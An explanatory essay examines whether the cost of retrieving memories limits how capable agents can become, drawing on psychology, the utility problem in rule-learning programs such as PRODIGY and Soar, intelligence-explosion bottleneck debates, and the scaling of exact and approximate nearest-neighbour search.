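# Whether memory retrieval costs limit the growth of capability in intelligent agents

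## The argument that retrieval could limit capability

In memory retrieval, an agent selects items to use in its current task from everything it has retained. An agent here is any person or computer program that acts to complete tasks. Retrieval takes time and effort, and sometimes turns up the wrong item. Psychologists have studied failures of human memory for more than a century, and engineers now see similar failures in AI systems that keep notes on their past work.

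An agent that knows more has more to search. If finding the right facts gets harder fast enough as knowledge grows, at some point learning more would stop making the agent better at its tasks. That would limit its capability, meaning how well it performs across tasks of a given difficulty with given resources.

### Basic terms

Suppose a home cook wants the oven temperature for a particular lemon cake. Her store is everything she has kept and could consult: the recipes she knows by heart, the page open on the counter and the cookbooks on the shelf. The store size, N, is the total number of recipes. Retrieval is selecting the right one. An index, such as the alphabetical list at the back of a cookbook, is prepared in advance so that a search need not examine every item. A recipe for the same cake in a smaller tin is a distractor, because it competes with the right recipe and does not help.

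A language model, the kind of AI system behind chatbots, has counterparts to all three places. Its parametric memory is the knowledge in its weights (the numbers that training adjusts), like what the cook knows by heart. Its context is the text it can read directly while producing an answer, like the page on the counter. Many AI agents can also search an outside database, like the shelf. *Memory-Centric Continual Learning for AI Agents* (2026), a framework for how AI agents learn from experience, makes similar distinctions and counts text from a database as external memory even after the agent has copied it into its context.

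### The argument in four steps

No single author sets out the whole argument. The following is a reconstruction from work in several fields.

1. More capable agents hold more knowledge.
2. The larger the store, the harder it is to select the items that a task needs.
3. Past some store size, the added cost of selection exceeds the added benefit of knowing more.
4. From that size on, more knowledge no longer raises performance.

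Some researchers treat the first step as close to true by definition. *A Definition of AGI* (Hendrycks, Song and colleagues, 2025) splits general intelligence into ten equally weighted abilities, including general knowledge, storing new memories and retrieving old ones. Between GPT-4 (2023) and GPT-5 (2025), the total score rose from 27% to 57% and the knowledge score from 8 to 9 out of 10, while the retrieval score stayed at 4. Those models are old now, and the retrieval score combines fluency with the avoidance of made-up facts. Still, the scores show that retrieval need not improve when other abilities do.

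Anderson and Schooler (1991) gave a classic statement of the second step in psychology. In *Reflections of the Environment in Memory*, they argued that any system with a vast stock of memories must sometimes fail to find one, since it is "too expensive to maintain access to an unbounded number of items." *The Oracle That Forgot the Milk*, an essay on the forum LessWrong, reaches the same conclusion from the premise that information does not come labelled with its relevance. For AI agents, *Memory-Centric Continual Learning for AI Agents* gives more mundane reasons: duplicate, outdated and conflicting entries pile up and add noise to searches, while indexing and deletion require more resources.

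*Cognitive Agent Compilation for Explicit Problem Solver Modeling* (2026) describes an agent that solved problems using a growing base of explicit knowledge, which it searched by similarity. As the base grew, the search increasingly missed newly added entries. The researchers ended the experiment at the 28th problem, where the agent was still stuck after 150 iterations. This was a proof of concept with one retrieval method, and the researchers concluded that it needed a more selective one.

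Anderson and Schooler also provide the reasoning for the third step. Let p be the probability that the present task needs a given memory, G the gain from retrieving it and C the cost of considering it. A sensible search considers memories from the most to the least likely to be needed and stops when C exceeds pG. Rarely needed memories therefore stop being worth considering, even though they are still stored. *Continual Learning of Domain Knowledge from Human Feedback in Text-to-SQL* (2025) gives a modern example, an agent that learns from human corrections how to turn questions into database queries. Once its notes covered most of what the test questions required, the difficulty of searching a larger store outweighed the benefit of adding more notes.

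*Memory-Centric Continual Learning for AI Agents* reports a more dramatic result. It compares an agent using a memory system called Mem0 with the same agent without accumulated memory. Memory raised scores by about 3 percentage points after 64 training dialogues but lowered them by nearly 12 after 256. However, the store never grew past 3,858 tokens (the word fragments in which models read text), or a few pages. A store that small is trivial to search, so the harm probably came from what the notes contained and how the agent used them.

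None of these sources establishes the fourth step for intelligent agents in general. The nearest precedent is the "utility problem" of the 1980s, when some rule-learning programs slowed down as they learned. A plateau may also only mean that some other resource has run short. *Memory-Centric Continual Learning for AI Agents* proposes that an agent's avoidable errors depend on whichever of four resources is scarcest: experience, storage, the amount of text it may read per question, or the effort it spends on upkeep. Adding more of the scarcest resource moves the plateau. In one test, letting a model read four times as much retrieved text per question raised its score by 0.89 points when the store held an eighth of the conversation history and by 3.82 points when it held all of it. An agent with the full history and the smaller reading allowance would have looked closer to its limit than it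 was.

### Three claims that are easy to confuse

Much of the disagreement about retrieval comes from running together claims of very different strength:

- Retrieval costs something.
- The cost of retrieval grows with N.
- The growth of that cost sets a practical ceiling, a level of performance beyond which more knowledge or skill brings no net gain at any affordable cost.

The first claim is true of every physical system and implies very little. *Conditional Memory via Scalable Lookup* (Cheng, Tian and colleagues, 2026) provides a counterexample to the inference from the first claim to the second. It describes a language model with a built-in lookup table. The model uses a fixed formula to turn the last few tokens into an address and reads the entry there, which takes the same number of steps however large the table is. As the researchers enlarged the table from about 258,000 slots to 10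 million, the model's predictions kept improving with no extra computation per token. This kind of lookup is easy, though, because it matches exact short strings and doesn't involve judging which of many loosely related facts would help with a problem.

The second claim does not imply the third either. *The Library Theorem*, an essay on AI agents that search their own notes, compares the total search work over a session of T steps in which the notes keep growing. Without an index, the total grows as T², because each search reads through everything so far. With an index, it grows as T log T. Searching takes more work for both agents as they learn more, but with an index the increase is so gradual that other demands on resources would usually matter first.

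The word "cost" is also ambiguous, because it can mean time, money or lost accuracy, and reducing one may increase another. *Memory-Centric Continual Learning for AI Agents* reports a comparison on 180 questions about long conversations. It scores answers by their word overlap with the correct answer and uses the number of input tokens as a proxy for money, because AI companies commonly charge by the token.

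| How the agent used its store | Score | Input tokens | Seconds |
|---|---|---|---|
| Read everything | 4.63% | 730 | 0.154 |
| Searched it | 4.29% | 226 | 0.154 |
| Searched it and summarised the results | 3.91% | 44 | 0.367 |

The summaries cut the input by 94% but more than doubled the waiting time. All three accuracy scores are very low, so that column deserves less weight than the other two.

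Retrieving more can reduce an agent's accuracy even when time and money are not constraints. *Learning to Accumulate Knowledge with Mutual Information* (2026) tested agents on ALFWorld, a set of simulated household tasks, with collections of written advice from different sources. With the collection from Google's Gemini, success fell from 38.8% when the agent retrieved three entries per task to 20.6% when it retrieved fifteen. A better collection, produced by the paper's own method, kept most of its benefit at fifteen entries. The researchers varied how much the agent retrieved, not how much it had stored, so the drop supports the first claim as far as accuracy is concerned but leaves the second open.

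### A model of benefit and cost

A simple calculation shows what the third claim depends on. Suppose each task needs one fact, and the chance that it needs the i-th most used fact is proportional to i^-s, where s is greater than 1. This is a power law, a distribution in which a few items account for most of the use. Word frequencies roughly follow one, and Cheng and colleagues rely on the same skew when they suggest keeping the most used parts of their table in faster hardware.

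An agent that stores the N most used facts fails whenever a task needs a rarer one. The sum of i^-s over all facts beyond N is close to N^-(s-1)/(s-1), so the uncovered share of demand falls as N^-(s-1). *Memory-Centric Continual Learning for AI Agents* uses the same result for storage capacity. If s = 1.5 and the constant is set to 1 for simplicity, the benefit of the store is 1 - N^-0.5. A hundred facts then cover 90% of demand, ten thousand cover 99% and a million cover 99.9%.

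Now subtract the cost of a search, in the same units. If the agent has to examine every item, the cost is cN. Let c be 10^-6, so that examining one item costs a millionth of the value of a completed task. The best store size is the one at which the next fact adds exactly as much cost as benefit:

0.5 × N^-1.5 = c, which gives N = (0.5/c)^(2/3), or about 6,300.

If an index makes the cost grow only as c ln N, the condition changes to

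0.5 × N^-1.5 = c/N, which gives N = 1/(4c²), or 2.5 × 10^11.

In a middle case, memory considers items in order of how likely they are to be useful, as Anderson and Schooler assume, so searches for commonly needed items end early. With s = 1.5, the average number of items examined then grows as the square root of N.

| Cost of a search | Best store size | Benefit minus cost at that size |
|---|---|---|
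| cN | 6,300 | 0.981 |
| c√N | 1,000,000 | 0.998 |
| c ln N | 250,000,000,000 | 0.99997 |

Demand and c are the same in every row, so the growth rate alone changes the best store size by a factor of forty million. It therefore determines whether an agent would ever reach the limit. The values of s and c are illustrative, and different values would shift every row.

The table also shows that a ceiling can exist without mattering much. Even under the worst growth rate, an agent that stops at 6,300 facts gets 98% of the benefit of perfect knowledge. If it continues to 100,000 facts, with the cost still at cN, the net benefit falls to 0.90, and at a million it falls to zero. An agent that can decline to store facts, or delete them, would level off instead of getting worse.

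### How greater capability moves the curves

So far the model holds the agent fixed, but a more capable agent may well search faster. If its hardware is a thousand times faster and time is the only cost, c drops to 10^-9, and the best store size under linear search rises a hundredfold, to about 630,000. A better index would help far more, because it changes how quickly the search cost grows with the size of the store. Greater skill at telling similar items apart would reduce the part of the cost that comes from errors.

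But capable agents also take on harder tasks, which probably draw on rarer facts, and a value of s closer to 1 represents this. At s = 1.2, with c back at 10^-6 and linear search, the best store size rises to about 26,000, but the net benefit there falls to 0.84, so about a sixth of the possible value is lost to the ceiling. Tasks that need many facts at once are harder still. The store of 6,300 covers 98.7% of single requests, but it covers all of twenty independent requests only 78% of the time.

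The benefit curve can also move the other way. An agent that reasons well can derive some facts instead of storing them, which weakens the first step of the argument. *Memory-Centric Continual Learning for AI Agents* notes effects in both directions: a model that already knows a lot from training has less to store, and a model that is good at combining evidence gets more out of a given store. Only measurements on agents of different ability can show which effect is larger.

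### Retrieval among the proposed bottlenecks

The idea that something might limit the growth of intelligence is much older than current AI agents. In 1965 the mathematician I. J. Good suggested that a machine able to design better machines would set off an "intelligence explosion." In January 2011 the futurist Anders Sandberg asked an email list what would limit the speed of such a process, and offered seven candidates: economic growth, investment, gathering empirical information, software complexity, hardware, bandwidth and delays due to the speed of light. His list did not include retrieval, but he added that people could suggest many more.

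Loosemore and Goertzel (2011), in *Why an Intelligence Explosion is Probable*, answered the list item by item. They aimed to show only that AI could get from human level to perhaps a hundred or a thousand times that. They expected heavy investment once a human-level system existed. They doubted that experiments had already reached their physical speed limit, because laboratories complain about a shortage of scientists, not about how slowly nature works. If software proved too complex to improve, they argued, the system could move to faster hardware. They also argued that needing a supercomputer for the first system would delay only the early stages, and that light-speed delays would not be a limit within the range they were considering.

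Their answer on bandwidth is the one most relevant to retrieval. They conceded that every part of a system's working memory might need to connect to every other part, which would make the wiring grow explosively and working memory hard to enlarge. But they replied that speed could increase by several orders of magnitude first. For retrieval, this reply addresses only search time. Faster hardware shortens a search but doesn't make an agent any less likely to be misled by a distractor.

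In *Against the singularity hypothesis*, the philosopher David Thorstad (2024) gives five reasons for doubting an intelligence explosion, one of which is bottlenecks. An algorithm consists of parts such as search, computation and storage. If the parts that take nine-tenths of the running time can be sped up and the rest cannot, the whole becomes at most ten times faster. An agent that spent a tenth of its time on retrieval would face this limit if retrieval could not be made faster, and the limit would tighten if a growing store increased that fraction. This limits speed, but an agent with enough time could still do the task. Thorstad also grants that artificial agents excel at maintaining large stocks of knowledge, which counts against treating retrieval as the bottleneck.

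A similar argument is based on computational complexity. The writer Ramez Naam argued that if the difficulty of designing a mind grows with the square of its intelligence, then an AI twice as intelligent as the team that built it could design a successor only 70% as intelligent as itself. *Complexity no Bar to AI* numbers the premises of such arguments and disputes each one. Growth rates leave out constant factors, which can differ enormously between agents. They often describe exact solutions to worst cases, when an approximate answer to a typical case would be enough. An agent can also acquire more hardware, and a small advantage in ability can bring a large advantage in results. All four objections apply to retrieval too. The second applies, for example, because a cook can use a good lemon cake recipe without proving that it is the best one on the shelf.

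More recent disputes about bottlenecks have concerned other resources. Forethought's *Will Compute Bottlenecks Prevent a Software Intelligence Explosion?* (2025) treats the need for computing power to run experiments as one of the strongest objections to rapid self-improvement. Two versions of the model in *Will Compute Bottlenecks Prevent an Intelligence Explosion?* (2025) give opposite answers on whether research labour can readily replace computing power. Forethought's *Data bottlenecks won’t prevent an intelligence explosion* expects limits on training data to cause only a slowdown, whereas the sceptics in Transformer's *A data bottleneck could slow the superintelligence race* think that even learning to do AI research takes a lot of real-world experience.

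### Looking up against working out

Retrieving a stored answer takes effort, but working it out usually takes more, so memory can be seen as mostly a way of saving effort. *Memory as a Computational Resource* (Dasgupta and Gershman, 2021) reviewed evidence that people reuse the results of earlier thinking in mental arithmetic, mental imagery, planning and judgements of probability. Programmers do the same thing deliberately when they save the result of a calculation so that the program need not repeat it.

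How much effort filing an answer saves depends on how often the agent reuses it. Suppose that working out an answer takes 100 units of effort, filing it takes 30 and finding it again takes 5. Filing saves effort overall the first time the agent needs the answer again. If the store then grows until finding the answer takes 90 units, the agent must reuse the answer three times to recover the effort of filing it. Once finding it takes more than 100, the agent would do better to start from scratch each time. The rate at which search effort grows therefore matters here too, but the threshold is the effort of rederiving the answer, which is very high for many facts. Some facts cannot be rederived at all. The cook, for example, cannot work out by reasoning alone what temperature her grandmother used.

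Cheng and colleagues measured the saving inside a language model. Ordinary models have no built-in lookup, so they use several early layers to reconstruct fixed information, such as a familiar name. The researchers compared a model of 27 billion parameters that had a lookup table with one that had the same number of parameters and used the same amount of computation but had no table. The table raised scores on MMLU, a test of general knowledge, by 3.4 points. Scores on BBH, a test of reasoning, rose by 5.0 points, apparently because the early layers were free for other work. In smaller models with a fixed total size, the best results came from giving the table 20% to 25% of the parameters that are inactive on any one token. Beyond that share, predictions got worse because the table displaced the parts of the model that reason.

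## Rule-learning programs that slowed down as they learned

In the late 1980s, AI researchers encountered a measurable form of the retrieval problem. They had built programs that learned from experience so they could solve problems faster, but some got slower the more they learned. Steven Minton, who studied one of these programs, called this the utility problem.

### How a learned rule can cost more than it saves

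The programs were production systems, which store knowledge as if-then rules and keep facts about the current situation in a working memory. On each cycle, the program compares its rules with those facts, acts on one or more rules whose conditions all hold, and updates the working memory. The comparison, called matching, is a kind of retrieval in which the current facts determine which stored rules the program uses.

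Suppose a program has to stack block A on block B, and B on C. If it starts by putting A on B, it will have to take A off again before it can move B. *An Empirical Approach to Solving the General Utility Problem in Speedup Learning*, by Chaudhry and Holder, gives an example rule: if the goals are X on Y and Y on Z, do Y on Z first. The program can learn a rule like this from its mistake. The rule prevents wasted moves, but the program now has to check on every cycle whether it applies, and usually it doesn't.

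A made-up example shows how learning more rules can slow a program down. Without learning, a problem takes 1,000 cycles of 10 milliseconds each, or 10 seconds. A hundred learned rules cut this to 500 cycles, but checking each rule adds 0.05 milliseconds to every cycle. Each cycle then takes 15 milliseconds, and the problem takes 7.5 seconds. Another 400 rules cover rarer situations and only reduce the number of cycles to 400. Each cycle now takes 35 milliseconds, so the problem takes 14 seconds, longer than it did without learning.

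Minton's program, PRODIGY, worked out why a choice had succeeded or failed and turned the explanation into a general rule. Minton, Carbonell and colleagues (1987), in *Acquiring Effective Search Control Rules*, set the test that such a rule has to pass: its cumulative benefits must outweigh the cumulative costs of checking whether it applies. PRODIGY estimated the balance for each rule as

utility = average saving when it applies × how often it applies − average cost of matching it.

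A rule that saves 200 milliseconds when it applies, but applies in only one of every hundred checks, saves an average of 2 milliseconds per check. If each check takes 3 milliseconds, the rule slows the program down.

PRODIGY discarded the rules that failed and typically kept only about 20% of those it generated, according to *Book Review*, Zito-Wolf's (1991) assessment of Minton's book on the system. With the remaining rules, it solved problems two to three times faster in three simple domains, nearly matching hand-written rules. Zito-Wolf also pointed out that when several rules help with the same problem, the program can credit a poor rule with some of a good rule's savings, and so may discard the wrong one.

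Gratch and DeJong's system *COMPOSER* used statistical tests to adopt only rules that were very likely to help. Chaudhry and Holder took the cruder approach of keeping every rule but stopping learning early. In their experiments, the effort needed to solve problems fell and then rose as rules accumulated, reaching its lowest point after fewer than five training problems.

All these methods avoid the slowdown by limiting what the program knows, and none raises the amount it can know before it slows down. Doorenbos (1995), in *Production Matching for Large Learning Systems*, objected that this defeats the long-term purpose if a capable system needs vast amounts of knowledge. Faster matching would instead reduce the time a rule must save to be worth keeping, so the program could keep more rules. How to speed up matching depends on whether the slowdown comes from a few rules that are very slow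 to match or from a great many that each match quickly.

### Individually expensive rules

A rule's conditions can contain variables, and the matcher has to find every combination of facts that satisfies all the conditions together. Tambe and Kalp (1992) explain in *An Efficient Algorithm for Production Systems with Linear-Time Match* that a rule with C conditions can produce on the order of W^C partial matches in a working memory of W facts. With 20 facts and five conditions, that is 3.2 million partial matches.

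In 1990, Milind Tambe, Allen Newell and Paul Rosenbloom described the problem in Soar, a general problem-solving program that turns the results of its own reasoning into new rules. To address it, they restricted what rules and facts could express, allowing an object only one value for each attribute. A matcher following a chain of conditions then never had to branch, so the work of matching a rule grew only in proportion to its number of conditions. Tambe and Kalp used the restriction to build a matcher that ran more than ten times faster than the standard one.

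The restriction made some simple things awkward to express. A programmer could no longer list three blocks as being on the table, but had to arrange them in a structure, such as a chain from left to right. Kim and Rosenbloom add in *Bounding the Cost of Learned Rules* that the same task can need many more rules, and that the learned rules can become too specialised.

Kim and Rosenbloom found a less restrictive remedy by asking why a learned rule would take more computation than the reasoning it replaces. In one test, Soar found routes across a grid of points. One learned rule contained a chain of conditions, each requiring the next point to be adjacent to the last. As the matcher followed the chain, the number of partial matches rose from 4 to 16, 64, 255, 1,011 and then 3,989.

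Soar had not explored all those routes when it first solved the problem, because other rules guided its choice of direction. The learning procedure was designed to leave this guidance out of the new rules, since it affected only the speed of the search, not the correctness of the answer, and a rule with fewer conditions applies more widely. But without the guidance, the matcher had to search the routes that Soar had originally avoided.

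Kim and Rosenbloom changed the procedure so that a learned rule kept the guidance and structure of the original reasoning, and the matcher merged equivalent partial matches. They proved that, in the same situation, using the rule never generates more partial matches than the original reasoning did. The corresponding grid rule never had more than 4 partial matches at any condition.

The timings agreed with the proof. With ordinary learned rules, grid problems with six-step routes took 8 times as long as with no learning, and those with seven-step routes took about 80 times as long. With the new rules, both took less than half as long as with no learning. In a puzzle about placing four queens on a small chessboard, an ordinary rule generated more than eight million partial matches and the program ran out of memory. The new version solved it three to four times faster than Soar did without learning.

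The proof covers only the situation in which Soar learned the rule. The rule could still take a lot of computation in a different situation, although Kim and Rosenbloom had not come across such a case. The proof also does not limit the total computation needed for a very large number of rules.

### Swamping by many cheap rules

Researchers call that second form of slowdown "swamping" or the "average growth effect". In 1992, Doorenbos, Tambe and Newell tested it on a much larger scale than before. Their Soar program routed messages through an imaginary organisation of 61 people. It started with 1,819 rules and learned 10,112 more while solving 200 problems.

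The result was better than the researchers had expected. On ten separate test problems, the program needed about seven times fewer decisions after learning than before. The number of partial matches per decision did not grow. The time per decision started at 1.28 seconds and grew by about 0.47 seconds per 10,000 rules, and the researchers could not say why. These figures imply that, at this size, learning still made the program about five times faster overall.

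Doorenbos (1993), in *Matching 100,000 Learned Rules*, reported on a system with 113,938 learned rules and found that the two best algorithms of the time for matching rules scaled poorly. His 1995 thesis extended the test to seven Soar systems, most of which other researchers had built for their own purposes. The tasks included assembling circuit boards, scheduling work in a windshield factory and classifying radar images. As the number of rules grew from 10,000 to 100,000, the time to process one change in working memory rose about tenfold in every system. The average stayed under 30 milliseconds, but a single decision involves many such changes, and several of the systems became too slow to reach 100,000 rules by running normally.

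Doorenbos also found that the slowdown persisted when the systems matched the same facts. A system that has learned more behaves differently and might generate facts that are harder to match. To rule out this explanation, he recorded one sequence of changes to working memory for each system and replayed it with different numbers of rules.

### Why the matcher slowed down

The standard matcher, Rete, was already a kind of index. It stores partial matches instead of comparing every rule with every fact on each cycle. A rule might have three conditions: block x is on block y, y is to the left of z, and z is red. Rete keeps a list of the facts that satisfy each condition on its own, and lists of the combinations that satisfy the first condition, the first two, and so on. Join nodes between these lists check that shared variables match, for example that the y in "x is on y" is the same block as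 the y in "y is to the left of z".

This saves work in two ways. If a block turns red, Rete updates the list of red blocks and rechecks only the combinations that depend on that change. If a thousand rules begin with the same two conditions, Rete checks those conditions once for all thousand rules.

Earlier studies had suggested that a matcher like this would hardly slow down as rules accumulated. In systems with about 100 to 1,000 rules, a new fact was relevant to only 20 or 30 of them, regardless of the total. But people had written those rules, and programmers tend to divide a task into small parts with a few rules for each. The learning programs did not organise their rules this way, and many of the rules shared very general conditions, such as "the current task is to make a prediction". As a result, a typical fact was relevant to about 10,000 rules out of 100,000.

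Nearly all the resulting work was wasted. In the circuit-board system, most of the learned rules each concerned a single slot on a single board. Their first few conditions were identical, and whenever those conditions held, Rete activated a join node for every slot the system had learned about. All but a few of these nodes had nothing to join, because the system was not attending to those slots. This also helps explain the puzzle of 1992, because the researchers had counted partial matches, and an activation that finds nothing to join produces no partial matches.

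### How unlinking removed most of the slowdown

Doorenbos (1994), in *Combining Left and Right Unlinking*, presented a fix for this slowdown. Each join node takes a list of single facts on its right and a list of combinations of facts on its left. If the left list is empty, a new fact on the right has nothing to combine with, so the matcher disconnects the node from the right list until something appears on the left. This is called right unlinking. Left unlinking disconnects the node from the left list while the right list is empty. Neither changes which rules match, because the matcher skips only activations that could not have produced a match.

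The two methods conflict when both lists are empty. A node disconnected from both would never become active again, even when it should. Doorenbos solved this by leaving the node attached to whichever list became empty first. He proved that no other way of combining the two methods wastes fewer activations, apart from one possible activation per node at the start.

He then counted activations per change in working memory, averaged over runs in which each system learned more than 100,000 rules:

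| Task | Useful | Wasted, no unlinking | Wasted, right only | Wasted, both |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Circuit-board assembly | 15.4 | 2,214.8 | 503.3 | 0.11 |
| Message routing | 19.6 | 1,248.4 | 14.0 | 0.16 |
| Windshield scheduling | 22.8 | 7,561.7 | 13.4 | 0.28 |
| Radar classification | 9.8 | 1,570.7 | 87.9 | 0.12 |
| Concept learning, fixed features | 7.1 | 2,302.9 | 1.2 | 0.20 |
| Concept learning, random features | 13.6 | 2,338.2 | 4.8 | 2.29 |
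| Job-shop scheduling | 21.7 | 4,020.1 | 44.1 | 0.22 |

In the windshield system, Rete had performed more than 300 useless activations for each useful one. With both kinds of unlinking, useful activations outnumbered useless ones in every system.

In the worst case, though, wasted activations can still multiply the total number of activations by 1 + ½√n, where n is the number of join nodes. With a million nodes, that is a factor of about 500. Without unlinking, the worst-case factor grows in proportion to n.

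Five of the seven systems passed 100,000 rules with no significant increase in matching time. The windshield system still slowed by a factor of about 2.5, and the concept learner that used random features by about 2.8. In his thesis, Doorenbos found that the improved matcher was roughly a hundred times faster than ordinary Rete at 100,000 rules. He also ran the concept learner with fixed features past a million rules, again without a significant increase in matching time. This was a favourable case because the system always examined features in the same order, so its rules shared unusually many conditions.

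### Searching once or at every step

How much a program slows down also depends on how often it searches its memory. A case-based system stores whole solved problems, finds one that resembles the new problem, and adapts the old solution. Francis and Ram compared such systems with rule learners like PRODIGY in *A Comparative Utility Analysis of Case-Based Reasoning and Control-Rule Learning Systems*. A rule learner matches its rules at every step, whereas a case-based system searches its library once per problem.

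Suppose that learning cuts a problem from 1,000 steps to 100, and that looking up the possible actions takes one unit of work per step. Learning then saves 900 units. The rule learner matches its rules at each of the 100 remaining steps, so it ends up slower than before if matching takes more than 9 units per step. The case-based system searches only once, so it ends up slower only if that search takes more than 900 units.

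This makes case-based systems more resistant to swamping but not immune. If search time grows in proportion to the size of the library, it will eventually exceed any fixed saving. The comparison also assumes that adapting an old solution takes about as long per step as ordinary problem solving, and that both kinds of learning remove the same number of steps. Francis and Ram acknowledged that either assumption could fail, and that hardly anyone had tested very large case libraries.

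In a shorter paper, *The Utility Problem in Case-Based Reasoning*, Francis and Ram also argued that parallel hardware would not completely solve the problem. Many processors can compare cases at the same time, but picking the best of n candidates still takes time that grows at least as fast as log n. In their longer analysis, they were more optimistic about such slow growth, because the slowdown may never exceed the savings if a limited set of knowledge is enough for the domain.

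### Exact matching and fuzzy relevance

The rule-learning programs are the clearest case in which researchers expected more knowledge to slow an agent down and then observed it. Most of the slowdown from the number of rules came from the matching algorithm. Systems that seemed to be approaching a limit at tens of thousands of rules went well beyond it with the same knowledge and a better matcher.

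Doorenbos acknowledged that his result has a limited scope. He increased the number of rules but not the number of facts they had to match. Matching even a single rule can still take impractically long in the worst case. Most importantly, he dealt only with exact matching, in which a rule applies only if all its conditions hold. He noted that retrieving past cases requires partial matching, and that it was unclear whether similar techniques would work for it.

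Unlinking works because a single unmet condition is enough to exclude a rule. Past cases can seldom be excluded so easily, because a case can be useful even if it differs from the present one in several respects, and a similarity search gives every stored item some score. *Memento* (2025), a paper on agents built from language models, warns that most such agents keep adding cases without selection and so run into the classic swamping problem.

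Unlike exact matching, similarity search can also return knowledge that doesn't fit the problem. However slow Rete became, it still found exactly the rules whose conditions held, so the delay didn't change the answer. The agent in *Cognitive Agent Compilation for Explicit Problem Solver Modeling* stalled and sometimes retrieved knowledge unrelated to the problem, which more time would not have fixed.

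## How long it takes to search a larger store

Search time depends on the method as well as the size of the store, and the methods available depend on what the agent knows about the item it wants. A cook who knows a recipe's exact title can look it up directly. If she wants a cake similar to her grandmother's lemon cake, she has to compare recipes, which is much harder to speed up.

### Searching for an exact key

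The simplest method is a full scan, which examines every item, so its time grows in proportion to N.

A hash table avoids nearly all of those comparisons. The program applies a fixed formula to the item's key, such as a title, and gets a number that serves as the item's address. To find the item again, it repeats the formula and looks at that address. Two keys sometimes get the same address, so the program may have to try a second or third place. As long as the table has spare room, the average number of tries stays the same however many items it holds. The lookup table that Cheng and colleagues built into a language model works this way. Researchers still find faster hash tables. Quanta Magazine's *The Year in Computer Science* (2025) describes how Andrew Krapivin, then an undergraduate, invented one that disproved a long-standing conjecture about how fast they can be.

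A sorted tree keeps the keys in order. The program compares the wanted key with the middle one, discards the half that cannot contain it, and repeats. A thousand items take about 10 comparisons, a million take 20 and a billion take 30, so the time grows as log N. This is slower than hashing, but a tree can also find everything in a range, such as all the recipes the cook added in March.

### Searching for a similar item

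An agent often has no exact key. It may have only a description of its problem and want notes about similar problems. Many AI agents therefore store an embedding of each note, a list of numbers designed to be similar for related texts. *Agent Memory* (Omri, Gan and colleagues, 2026) describes several systems that turn a question into an embedding and return the notes with the closest embeddings, a method called nearest-neighbour search. Ordinary hashing can't find similar notes because it sends "lemon cake" and "lemon cakes" to unrelated addresses.

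Locality-sensitive hashing uses a formula that often gives similar items the same address. One version divides the space of embeddings with random cuts, and an item's address records which side of each cut it falls on. Suppose one cut leaves a close pair of items on the same side 90% of the time, and a distant pair 81% of the time. With 66 cuts, a distant item has about a one in a million chance of matching the query on all of them. In a store of a million items, only about one irrelevant item would therefore share the query's address.

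However, a close item matches on all 66 cuts only about once in a thousand tries. The program therefore needs about a thousand tables, each with its own random cuts, and looks up the query in every one. A billion items need 98 cuts and more than 30,000 tables. In this example, the work grows as the square root of N. The exponent is ln 0.9 / ln 0.81 = 0.5, and it approaches 1 as the two probabilities get closer together.

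The exponent therefore depends on how accurate an answer the agent needs. *Algorithms and Hardness for Linear Algebra on Geometric Graphs* (2020) gives a guaranteed query time of about N^(1/c²) for estimating the distance to the nearest item to within a factor of 2c. With c = 2, the estimate can be off by a factor of four and the exponent is 0.25. Reducing c to 1.1 raises the exponent to 0.83, which removes most of the advantage over a full scan.

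Graph search has no such guarantee but usually works better. *LAANN* (Kang, Yang and Li, 2026) describes the basic procedure. Before any search, the program links each item to some of its near neighbours. A search starts at a fixed entry point and keeps a short list of the items closest to the query found so far. At each step, it visits the closest item on the list that it has not yet visited, measures the distance from the query to each of that item's neighbours, adds those neighbours to the list and drops the farthest items. It stops when it has visited everything on the list.

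The best-known version, HNSW (hierarchical navigable small world), adds layers. The top layer links a small sample of the items, and each layer below includes more, so the search covers long distances first and shorter ones later. If each layer holds a sixteenth of the items in the layer below, a million items need about five layers and a billion need seven or eight. Engineers therefore usually expect search time to grow roughly as log N, though that is a rule of thumb for typical data. Measured growth can be faster. *Mycelium-Index* (2026) reports about N^0.4 for its own graph index.

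The following table lists the number of comparisons for each method, assuming 100 nanoseconds per comparison. Graph search is assumed to take log₂ N steps with 32 comparisons each, and locality-sensitive hashing is assumed to have an exponent of 0.5.

| Method | What it finds | 1,000 items | 1 million | 1 billion | Time for 1 billion |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Full scan | Anything | 1,000 | 1,000,000 | 1,000,000,000 | 100 seconds |
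| Hash table | Exact key | 1–2 | 1–2 | 1–2 | 0.2 microseconds |
| Sorted tree | Exact key or range | 10 | 20 | 30 | 3 microseconds |
| Locality-sensitive hashing | Similar items | 32 | 1,000 | 32,000 | 3 milliseconds |
| Graph search | Similar items | 320 | 640 | 960 | 0.1 milliseconds |

A full scan of a thousand items takes only a tenth of a millisecond, so an agent with a small store hardly needs an index.

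### Why exact similarity search breaks down

A sorted tree works because its keys have a single order. If the wanted key comes before the middle one, the program can ignore everything after the middle. An embedding has hundreds or thousands of dimensions, one for each of its numbers. Cutting each of d dimensions once produces 2^d regions, which is more than a billion at d = 30. Most of those regions are then empty, and the nearest item could be in any of a huge number of neighboring regions.

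Distances also become more alike as dimensions increase. If a million points lie at random in a square, the nearest one to a query is typically about a thousand times closer than the average one. In a thousand-dimensional cube, it is less than 10% closer. To skip a group of items safely, a program has to show that all of them are farther away than the best item it has found. It can rarely show this when the margins are so narrow, so it examines most of the store. The effect is weaker for real embeddings than for random points, because texts on related subjects cluster together.

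Approximate search isn't guaranteed to find the nearest items. Engineers measure its accuracy by recall, the share of the true nearest items that the search returns. If it finds nine of the ten nearest, recall is 90%.

Most misses happen because the search stops too early. *Mycelium-Index* traced 1,343 missing neighbours from 1,000 queries and found that a candidate list four times as long would have caught 78% of them. The missing items ranked between fourth and fifth among the true neighbours on average, so they were not just marginal ones.

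Many individual queries can also have poor recall even when the average is good. *Per-Query Recall Guarantees for Approximate Nearest Neighbor Search in Dynamic Vector Databases* (2026) tested HNSW and another graph index, DiskANN, on a collection of 10 million items. Neither met recall targets of 90% or 99%, and between 47% and 96% of queries fell short even at the most thorough setting. But on two collections of 100 million items, where the queries resembled the stored data, HNSW met every target. Recall therefore depends heavily on the data and the queries, not just on store size. An agent whose queries are worded very differently from its notes may get worse results than those reported in benchmarks.

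### Measurements at a billion items

Kang and colleagues searched a billion items on one workstation with 128 gigabytes of memory, keeping most of the data on a solid-state drive. At 90% recall, a query took 13.87 milliseconds on average, and the machine handled about 1,150 queries per second. On 100 million items of the same kind, a query took 4.17 milliseconds. Searching ten times as many items therefore took 3.3 times as long. Part of that increase came from the larger test having less memory relative to its data.

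*NeuRoute* (2026) compares several methods on another billion-item collection:

| Method | Recall | Queries per second |
|---|---|---|
| DiskANN | 90.4% | 2,744 |
| NeuRoute | 90.3% | 2,414 |
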